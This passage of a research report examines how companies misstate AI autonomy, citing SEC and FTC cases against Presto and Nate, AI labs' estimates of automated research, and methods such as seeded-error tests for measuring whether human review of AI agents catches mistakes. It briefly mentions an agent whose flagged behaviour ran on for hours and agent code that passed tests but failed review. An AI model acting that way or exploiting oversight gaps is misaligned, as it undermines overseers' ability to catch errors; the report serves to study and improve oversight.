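US authorities accuse Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of a more extreme overstatement. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Nate promised to complete purchases on any shopping website. According to a civil complaint by the SEC (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming a user base that represented the whole world, and over 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all the orders.

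| Product and date | What the company told investors | What the official document reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto's own technology, January 2023 | "Non-intervention" above 95% | People entered 100% of orders | Settled findings |
| Presto with Hi Auto's technology, 2022 | 95% to 99% "automated order completion" | No rate for human involvement; Presto had not verified Hi Auto's figures | Settled findings |
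| Nate, February 2020 | 93% to 97% success, and over 99% on key sites | People completed virtually all orders | Allegation |
| Nate, spring 2021 | "Neural networks" carry out purchases | In June an employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero" | Allegation |

Presto corrected its claims in stages, and only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it first disclosed that it used off-site workers and that Hi Auto's technology ran the units at its largest customer. In November it added that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. In December it explained that this figure described a more advanced version at a few pilot restaurants, and that people handled 100% of orders at most of the others. It also reported an average non-intervention rate of 85% for its own technology, so by then its rate was below 95% even by its own definition.

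Saniger's criminal case may become the first of this kind to reach trial. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's June survey, notes that companies settled earlier cases without admitting or denying the findings. It lists a court conference in Saniger's case for 5 November 2026.

Other US cases from 2026 are less relevant to autonomy. Carrier Management (2026) reports an indictment accusing two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI for automating business tasks, of inventing nearly all the company's customers and revenue. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concerns projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. The SEC (2026) also alleges that a Texas man, Nathan Fuller, raised about $12.3 million partly by promising to trade cryptocurrency with AI bots. Counting every case that lawyers call "AI washing" would therefore overstate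 the number of firms that authorities have accused of exaggerating their AI's autonomy.

Regulators have also acted on claims made to buyers. The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Air AI falsely marketed a conversational product as able to replace human customer service staff. Air AI later agreed to a proposed settlement, which likewise contains no measured automation rate. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, and many of the most recent involved claims to other businesses.

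These cases can't show how common overstatement is. Authorities probably choose cases they can prove, so companies with incriminating messages are likely to be overrepresented. Nearly all the defendants sold AI or investments, so the cases reveal little about an ordinary bank or retailer that uses somebody else's system. Such firms may have their own reasons to overstate. An article in Law360, a legal news service, describes a newer theory under which shareholders can sue a company for attributing a business decision to AI when the company had other reasons for it.

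### How a legal threshold rewards a nominal reviewer

The law can make it worthwhile to add a reviewer who does very little. If an employer's tool rejects 9,500 graduate applicants without anyone reading their applications, staff could click through all the rejections in about 13 hours, at five seconds each.

| What the employer does | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Properly reviews every unread application | 950 hours |
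| Automates the rejections and reconsiders the 2% who ask | 95 hours |
| Has someone click "reject" 9,500 times | 13 hours |

The clicking doesn't meet the UK test of meaningful human involvement, but the employer suffers for that only if somebody finds out. The clicking saves about 82 hours compared with providing the legal safeguards, or £2,450 at £30 an hour. If the chance of discovery is 1%, a purely self-interested employer should offer the safeguards if the penalty would exceed about £245,000.

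The temptation was much greater before February 2026, because UK law then generally prohibited solely automated decisions of this kind. An employer that didn't qualify for an exception had to review every application properly, so nominal review saved 937 hours, or about £28,000. With the same chance of discovery, the penalty would have had to exceed £2.8 million for the expected loss to outweigh that saving.

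If the incentive argument is right, fewer UK employers should understate their systems' autonomy now that they can lawfully automate more decisions. The ICO could test this by repeating its talks with employers, which it finished just before the law changed. Some incentive to understate remains, because an employer may not want to tell 9,500 people that software rejected them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviews research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that the vast majority of it suggests people can't provide the protection that human oversight rules expect of them. He argues that these rules also create a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and reduce the accountability of vendors and policymakers. An agency may therefore approve a risky system that it might have rejected without a human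 reviewer.

Later experiments with AI agents support much of this, since participants missed many errors. But people given fuller information approved far fewer unsafe actions, so the claim that human review cannot work seems too strong. Green's argument about incentives depends only on the weaker claim that review often fails while the rules reward organisations for having it.

A nominal reviewer can also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system.

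The accounts clerk whose name is on 19 wrong payments is in this position. Her approval gives the company only a partial defence, because courts generally hold employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their work. It may better protect the vendor and the managers who chose the system and set her workload.

The operator can end up with the blame by accident or by design, and a company may add a reviewer because it expects the reviewer to catch errors. Elish's idea explains who benefits from the arrangement, but not why the company adopted it.

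### Lying, not looking and sincere error

Someone who makes a false statement about an AI's autonomy may be lying, may suspect a problem and avoid finding out, or may believe the statement and have no particular reason to doubt it. Any of these could lead to the same sentence in an annual report, but an investigator has several ways to tell them apart.

Internal messages are the most direct evidence that people at Presto knew its claims could mislead. In October 2022 a senior Presto executive warned colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers because the term implied that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023 another objected that the company was giving investors its 95% figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns.

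Even so, the order doesn't establish that Presto lied, because the SEC relied on a provision that a company can violate through negligence alone. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. In the Nate case, the main fraud charge alleges that Saniger acted knowingly or recklessly, so the SEC has to prove more than negligence.

The allegations against Saniger also include concealment. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, says he restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff the figures were a "trade secret". That explanation is less convincing if he was giving investors a rate of 93% to 97%, though companies do keep good figures secret. The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make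 sure test purchases went through, and had a list of potential investors whose later orders they should complete promptly. If these allegations are proved, it will be very hard to believe that Saniger was sincerely mistaken.

Without such messages, an investigator can ask whether the firm skipped an easy check. Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, yet the company published Hi Auto's rates without verifying them. It could have asked how many orders those people handled. This seems more like a failure to check than a lie, because Presto had a reason for doubt but lacked a detailed understanding of the technology.

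A skipped check alone is weak evidence that incentives were to blame, since people also skip checks when they feel sure of the answer. Anthropic never tried to open a website from its supposedly offline test machines, although that would have taken moments. The evidence would be stronger if a manager had refused a proposed check, or if the organisation had carefully checked only the figures that might be too low. Failing to check is much harder to excuse after a specific warning, such as the one Australia's employment department received in September 2023.

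An investigator can also check whether the error persists when it costs the firm money. Suppose a lender tells investors that its software settles 95% of applications without a person. The vendor charges £1 for each such application and bills the lender for 9,500 of the month's 10,000. If the lender disputes the bill because its staff decided 7,000 of them, it knew the real figure or could easily find it. If it pays without complaint, it may sincerely believe the 95%, or it may accept the extra £6,500 to keep investors happy, which is less likely the larger the overcharge.

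Overstatement is usually easier to investigate because the company has to pay the hidden workers. According to prosecutors, Nate used hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines, so its spending would have shown that people were doing a lot of work. Understatement doesn't show up in spending, because a manager who glances at a rejected application earns the same salary as one who reads it. A finance director could hardly overlook hundreds of contractors, but could easily and sincerely believe that managers read every application.

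Different people in one company may also make the same false statement for different reasons. Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other staff. If so, an employee who told a customer that the app was automatic may have believed it.

### Whether the error follows the audience

A firm that told investors its AI worked alone and told a regulator that people made the decisions would strongly support the incentive argument. Presto is the closest case. While it was reporting high automation rates to investors, its executives debated which terms to use with customers, because "automation" implied a lack of supervision. When it was under investigation, it emphasised in a filing that human agents reviewed and corrected orders to ensure accuracy.

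The Presto case fits only half of the argument's prediction. Presto overstated autonomy to investors, but its later disclosures about human involvement were closer to the truth, and the SEC doesn't accuse it of understating autonomy to anyone. The SEC also doesn't report which terms Presto finally used with customers.

A researcher could look for better cases fairly easily by comparing what companies say about the same system in annual reports, sales material and privacy notices, though any contradictions would need careful reading. Suppose a lender's software recommends an outcome for 10,000 loan applications, and staff confirm 9,000 of the recommendations in batches without opening the files. The lender could state in its annual report that it has automated 90% of decisions, and in its privacy notice that a member of staff approves every loan. Each statement has some basis, and different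 departments may have written them without noticing the contradiction. But if many firms claimed more automation in their annual reports than in their privacy notices, and few claimed less, incentives would be a likely explanation.

The employers who volunteered to speak to the ICO are harder to explain with this argument. An employer knowingly hiding automated rejections had good reason to decline, yet these employers showed their processes to a regulator that could still act against them. Most of those that mislabelled their tools seem to have made an honest mistake.

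Incentives may still have influenced what they believed. A vendor can sell a tool more easily by calling it "decision support", because the buyer then expects fewer legal duties. The employer's lawyers may accept the label because it makes their work simpler, and the hiring team repeats it in good faith, so the error can favour the firm without anyone lying.

That account is plausible, but the incentive argument becomes harder to disprove if concealment and openness both count as evidence for it. The argument should at least predict that false labels are more common where firms gain more from them, for example among employers with many applicants or in countries with stricter rules on automated decisions. The ICO's findings don't include such a comparison.

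### Changing the incentives

One remedy is to base legal duties on measurements of human review. An employer could treat rejections as human decisions only if its records showed that somebody had opened each file, and if regular tests with deliberately planted wrong scores showed that reviewers caught most of them.

Such a rule has drawbacks. The employer would have to monitor its own staff closely and prepare realistic test cases. These are difficult to write for hiring because experts may disagree about who deserves an interview. Small firms would find this hardest. Reviewers could also open files without reading them, or work carefully only when they expected a test. If the law required reviewers to catch 80% of errors, firms would have little reason to aim for 90% and would benefit from choosing easy test cases, so an outside body would probably have to set some of the tests.

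It would be simpler to give people the same rights whether or not a human was involved in the decision. In the graduate example, all 9,900 rejected applicants could then ask for reconsideration. If 2% did, the work would take 99 hours instead of 95, and the employer would gain almost nothing by misdescribing its process. But an employer that had already read every application carefully would also have to do this extra work, and would lose one of its reasons for reading them.

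Claims to investors need a different rule, because companies are tempted to hide human work from them. Regulators could require any published automation rate to count everyone who handles a transaction, wherever they work and whoever employs them. Under that rule, Presto's 95% rate would have been 0% for the original version of its own technology. Companies might object that this reveals their labour costs to competitors, and some would stop publishing rates. Fleischaker recommends an easier step, which is for companies to keep the supporting test results on file from the time they make a claim.

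Fines may not deter failing companies much. The SEC took Presto's financial condition into account and imposed no fine. The FTC agreed to an $18 million judgment against Air AI, but it required a payment of $50,000 and suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay the full amount. Charging executives personally may be a stronger deterrent, but criminal fraud cases require proof of what a particular person knew.

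If the law punishes only people who knew a claim was false, it also gives a firm a reason not to test whether its claims are true. A company that tests its reviewers and finds that they catch 10% of errors has created evidence that a court could use against it, while a competitor that never tested can plead ignorance. A negligence standard like the one in the Presto case reduces the advantage of not testing. Directors might also be liable for failing to oversee AI at all, but Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reports that courts in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, have not yet issued a final decision applying directors' duty of oversight to AI governance.

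Regulators could punish firms more heavily for failing to measure than for a poor result that they promptly report and correct. Some firms that reviewed decisions badly would then escape serious penalties, which would be unfair to the people they had already rejected unless the firms also had to reconsider those cases. But employers told the ICO about their processes voluntarily, and fewer would probably do so if the first to come forward had been fined.

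## How AI labs estimate the automation of their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to estimate how much of their own AI research is automated. The answer matters for safety, because AI that speeds up work on its successors leaves people less time to find and fix problems. The estimates are also a useful test of how well any organisation can measure how much its AI does. AI labs should find this easier than most organisations, such as banks and retailers, because they build the models, keep most of the records and have more expertise.

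The easiest method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them, but their estimates can be badly wrong even if they use the tools every day.

### METR's trial with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

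Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers could not easily notice the mistake, because someone who finishes a task with AI never learns how long it would have taken without it. They may also have overlooked the time they spent checking the AI's work. When METR ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

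The slowdown was measured only with the tools of early 2025, on a few developers working on code they knew very well. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and thought that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is a more lasting warning, because better tools don't show people how long the work would have taken without AI.

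METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR believes the true gains were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

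METR therefore treats the new figures as very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. Randomised trials are among the best checks on people's impressions, but they get harder to run as AI improves and fewer people agree to work without it.

### What staff say

In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents were judging what they felt able to hand over, so their answers reflect their trust in Claude as well as what it did. Two people who use Claude in the same way could also answer differently if only one of them counts work they check briefly as fully delegated.

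Anthropic's February 2026 risk report later used a smaller staff survey as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The surveys it published for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so each person made up more than 5% of the sample. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

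Estimating this is difficult partly because people tend to report how much faster they work when the company wants to know how much more valuable their work has become. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Both kinds of answer can be honest, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week for a project that hardly needs one.

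Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, either because they were better calibrated or because they overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample could also lean towards people with strong views about AI.

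### Code written by Claude and work led by Claude

Company records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

This measure counts lines of code by who wrote them. Suppose an engineer works out why a program keeps crashing and describes the fix in two sentences, and Claude then writes 200 lines. All 200 count as Claude's, although the engineer made the important decision. The measure also leaves out work that produces no code, such as deciding which experiment to run.

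People easily mistake the share of code that AI writes for a broader measure of automation. When Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, a widely shared post said that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that the figure is a share of code, not of people.

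The amount of code is also a poor measure of research. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. According to the later filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. The two figures may not count code in the same way, but research almost certainly didn't speed up more than fivefold in one quarter.

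Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled why more code need not mean faster research, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can help only up to a limit. For example, if researchers used to spend half their time on other work and write only the code they need, even instant coding could at most double the code they produce. Anthropic reports far more than double, so either much of the extra code adds little or the other work is less of a bottleneck than this example assumes.

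Anthropic's other main estimate comes closer to measuring autonomy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led the work. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the estimate and calls the change over 12 months "nothing short of a paradigm shift".

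The raters were Claude models, which calls for some caution because Claude made mistakes when it labelled human involvement in Anthropic's study of its customers. However, a constant tendency to give Claude too much credit can't explain the rise. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, February's figure would have been about 10% or more, but it was under 1%. The raters could still be making more mistakes now, because few projects were close calls in February, but by August there were probably many in which a person and Claude had each made some of the decisions.

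The 26% can't be compared with the 2025 survey to show a trend in delegation, because leading a piece of work is different from having it fully delegated to you. If Claude plans a series of experiments and a researcher reviews the results every evening, Claude may be leading the work, but the researcher hasn't fully delegated it. A researcher who specifies a small job exactly and never looks at it again has fully delegated the job but still led it.

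### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how coding agents were affecting the company's research by estimating the share of tasks they completed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

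Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The overall success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers give them. If a lab gave its agents only these two kinds of task, in equal numbers, they would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66% even if the agents had not improved.

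Such a shift is a real possibility at OpenAI. The company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. Researchers were also giving agents more complex tasks, which would lower the success rate, so the net effect is unclear.

According to the September report, OpenAI judged success at the time by using an AI classifier to look for evidence of what had happened on each task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could matter a lot if there were many. Suppose the classifier can settle only 50 of 100 tasks and finds that agents completed 23 of those unaided. The published rate would be 46%, but the true share of all 100 tasks completed unaided could be from 23% to 73%.

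A task can also count as a success even if a human intervened. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Quoting a success rate without saying whether it includes these tasks could make the agents look more than twice as independent as they were.

The same report says that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts running time, which can include hours an agent spends waiting for a program to finish. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, so the ratio does not mean that agents were doing three-quarters of the research.

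### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these figures come from the labs. METR, an outside organisation, examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

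METR saw data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also saw forecasts for a future model, according to its report, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

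Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

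METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic employees who answered informal Slack polls in October reported a much larger effect. According to Brinsa, they estimated that the company's strongest internal model made their own work about twelve times as fast, on average. METR gave the polls very little weight. Even if the answers were accurate, research overall may have sped up by less. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait days for a training run, and a researcher who tries ten times as many ideas may not find ten times as many good ones.

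Readers can check little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered, so Anthropic would have had difficulty hiding an unwelcome conclusion. But an outsider still can't tell whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

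METR compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

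The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the rate of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

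According to the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public wording therefore fairly stated the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its amended securities filing of 10 November said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

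METR's figure measures how fast the models improve, not how much the AI does alone. A lab could double that speed with an AI that never acts without approval. Brinsa describes METR's findings as mainly about AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

### Three percentages from one lab

The shares of work "written by" AI, "led by" AI and "completed unaided" by AI would differ even if every lab measured them perfectly. Suppose a lab completes 100 research tasks in a month. Researchers give 50 to agents and do the other 50 themselves, using AI to write much of the code.

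| Measure | What the lab counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 54,000 of 60,000 lines of code | 90% |
| Led by AI | 26 of all 100 tasks | 26% |
| Completed unaided | 23 of the 50 tasks given to agents | 46% |

The lab could truthfully tell a journalist that its research is 90%, 46% or 26% automated. The 46% leaves out the tasks that researchers kept for themselves. Agents completed only 23% of all the lab's work unaided, and those 23 tasks are not necessarily among the 26 that AI led. An agent may choose the whole approach to an experiment but need a researcher to restart it after a crash. Another may follow a researcher's detailed plan without further help.

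The measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lab gives its agents all 100 tasks next month, including the 50 harder ones that researchers used to keep. If agents complete 12 of the harder tasks unaided as well as the original 23, the unaided completion rate falls from 46% to 35%, even though the number of tasks they complete unaided rises from 23 to 35.

None of these figures measures how much of the agent's work people checked. Every number in the table would be the same whether the researchers examined the results of all 100 tasks or of only five before using them. "Unaided" means only that nobody intervened, whether a researcher watched the agent throughout and found nothing to correct or did not watch at all.

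Anthropic says that its engineers now direct and review Claude's work, but there is so much code that they probably don't read all of it closely. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and can carefully read 300 lines an hour. Reading everything would take under three hours a day at eight times the old output, and 15 hours at 45 times. Some of the extra code may be routine and need little attention, and another AI model may review part of the rest.

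## What to measure, with a worked example

To establish how much an agent does without an effective check, an organisation has to count the tasks the agent finishes and also measure how many of its errors people stop and how long the others go unnoticed. The seven measures below cover what the agent did, then what happened to its actions in review, and finally the mistakes that reviewers missed.

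| Measure | Who can collect it | Cost | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Vendor or deployer; the lab if it runs the product | Low: storing logs | Bundle many changes into one action |
| Share that ran with no prompt | Vendor or deployer, from the permission log | Low | Add prompts for harmless actions |
| Share a person opened, and for how long | Deployer; the vendor if staff review inside its product | Low, but it means monitoring staff | Tell staff to open everything and leave it on screen |
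| Share of planted errors caught | Deployer, usually with the vendor's help | Moderate: writing realistic errors | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers |
| Actions reversed later | Deployer | Moderate: linking each correction to the original action | Correct mistakes without recording them |
| Reach confirmed by test | Deployer; the vendor for systems it hosts | Moderate: repeating the test after each change | Test only the routes that are known to be closed |
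| Time from a wrong action to its discovery | Deployer; the lab for problems its own monitors flag | High: tracing each error to its origin | Stop looking for old errors |

A firm has to define an action before it can count them. An agent can delete 500 files with a single command, which is one action to a firm that counts commands and 500 to a firm that counts files. Either definition works if the firm keeps to it, but comparing firms is riskier because their definitions may differ. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls for its study of API customers, and it acknowledges that this gives more weight to agents that take many small steps than to agents that reach the same goal in a few.

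The time a person spends on a request is more informative than the click that opens it. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked their programmers' eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these showed who had fixed a hidden defect as reliably as time on the task did. A firm therefore has little reason to fit its reviewers with sensors. But time is a poor target, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better display can shorten reviews without making them less accurate.

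A count of reversed actions misses anything that nobody can reverse, such as an email to a customer, and it gives a lost scratch file the same weight as a lost database. A deployer could borrow the scale Anthropic used to grade harm in flagged coding sessions. On that scale, 0 is a fully reversible change confined to the user's workspace, 7 is harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm across a company.

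Discovery time has several parts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, proposes adding the time from an agent's action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that measured only time to detection would report 15 minutes for an incident that lasted nearly three hours.

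An average discovery time also leaves out every error that nobody has found. If a firm finds 30 of 90 missed errors, taking five days on average, it will report five days even though the other 60 remain unnoticed. It could even shorten the average by no longer checking old records. Reporting how many errors it found and how old each one was would at least show whether it was still looking.

### How 40% review can stop 10% of errors

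In a hypothetical example, a firm's agent takes 10,000 actions a week and asks for approval for 4,000 of them, so the firm reports 40% human review. This figure shows only how often the agent had to ask. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating a takeover button as proof that people have effective control, and an approval button doesn't prove it either.

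The firm plants 200 errors among the approval requests, and reviewers catch 50 of them, or 25%. With only 200 errors, chance could have shifted the result by several points. The 95% confidence interval is 25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 19% to 31%.

If the agent is equally likely to make a mistake in any action, 40% of its errors occur in actions that come with a prompt, and reviewers catch 25% of those. Review therefore stops 40% × 25% = 10% of all errors, with a range of roughly 8% to 12%. Anyone who took the firm's "40% human review" as the share of errors stopped would overestimate the protection fourfold.

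The agent may well make more errors in some kinds of action than others. If *s* is the share of errors that occur in prompted actions, and *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch, review stops *s* × *c* of all errors. The table is based on an assumed 100 errors a week, with *c* fixed at 25%.

| Where the 100 errors occur | Errors that come with a prompt | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
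|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in prompted actions | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Evenly across all actions | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 80 in unprompted actions | 20 | 5 | 95 |
| 95 in unprompted actions | 5 | About 1 | About 99 |

The range of 8% to 12% accounts for chance variation in the planted test but not for how errors cluster, which can matter much more. If 95 of the 100 errors occur in unprompted actions, even perfect reviewers would stop only five.

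Errors could cluster among the actions that need approval or among those that don't. Firms try to require approval for risky actions, which should put more of the serious errors in front of a reviewer. But users remove approval prompts for the things they do most often, such as running Python scripts, so nobody gets a chance to stop a mistake in those actions.

The record of which requests reviewers opened can help explain the low catch rate. In the same week, the reviewers open 1,500 of the 4,000 requests, for three minutes each on average, and approve the rest from the summary line. If they open planted requests at the same rate as real ones, they open about 75 of the 200. If all 50 catches come from those 75, the reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors they look at. In that case, giving them more time or fewer requests would help more than training them further. The 25% catch rate already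 includes the requests that nobody opened, so multiplying it by the share opened would count those misses twice.

The firm could also raise its review rate without catching any more errors. If it started counting 5,000 harmless file reads a week as actions and had the agent ask permission for each, the reported rate would rise to 60% (9,000 of 15,000), and reviewers would have more than twice as many prompts to answer.

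Pistillo and colleagues would plant errors across everything an agent does, including actions that nobody has to approve, and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the people. This measures the whole system. If the firm planted its 200 errors this way, spread evenly, it could expect its reviewers to catch about 20. But the firm would have to decide where to plant them, and the result would be accurate only if real errors occur in the same places.

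### What a clean sample rules out

To learn where errors occur, the firm can have someone check a random sample of all the agent's actions, whether or not they came with a prompt. Finding no problem in 300 actions doesn't necessarily mean that the agent makes hardly any mistakes.

If 1% of all actions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So a clean sample of 300 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1%, which in this example would be 100 wrong actions a week. By the rule of three, if *n* checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

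| Actions checked, with no problem found | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong actions a week | Time at five minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |

The rule holds only if the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses half of them, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. The sample also has to come from all the actions, because a clean sample of approved requests is no evidence about the 6,000 actions that ran without a prompt.

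The firm needs a larger sample to find out whether errors cluster. It could check 1,000 prompted and 1,000 unprompted actions, judging each as the agent proposed it, before anyone made corrections. If 100 errors a week were spread evenly across all actions, the checker should find about ten in each group. If 95 of those errors were in unprompted actions, the checker should find about 16 there and one among the prompted actions. A firm might reasonably do this check, which would take about 167 hours, once a year and after major changes.

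### Running a seeded error test

Other industries already plant errors to test people who look for rare problems. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers shows how to do this safely with an AI agent. The researchers changed only the text of the permission prompt that the tester saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. A deployer could adapt the method in five steps:

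1. Base the errors on mistakes the agent has really made, and include hard ones as well as obvious ones.
2. Change only what the reviewer sees, and confirm beforehand that approving a planted request does nothing.
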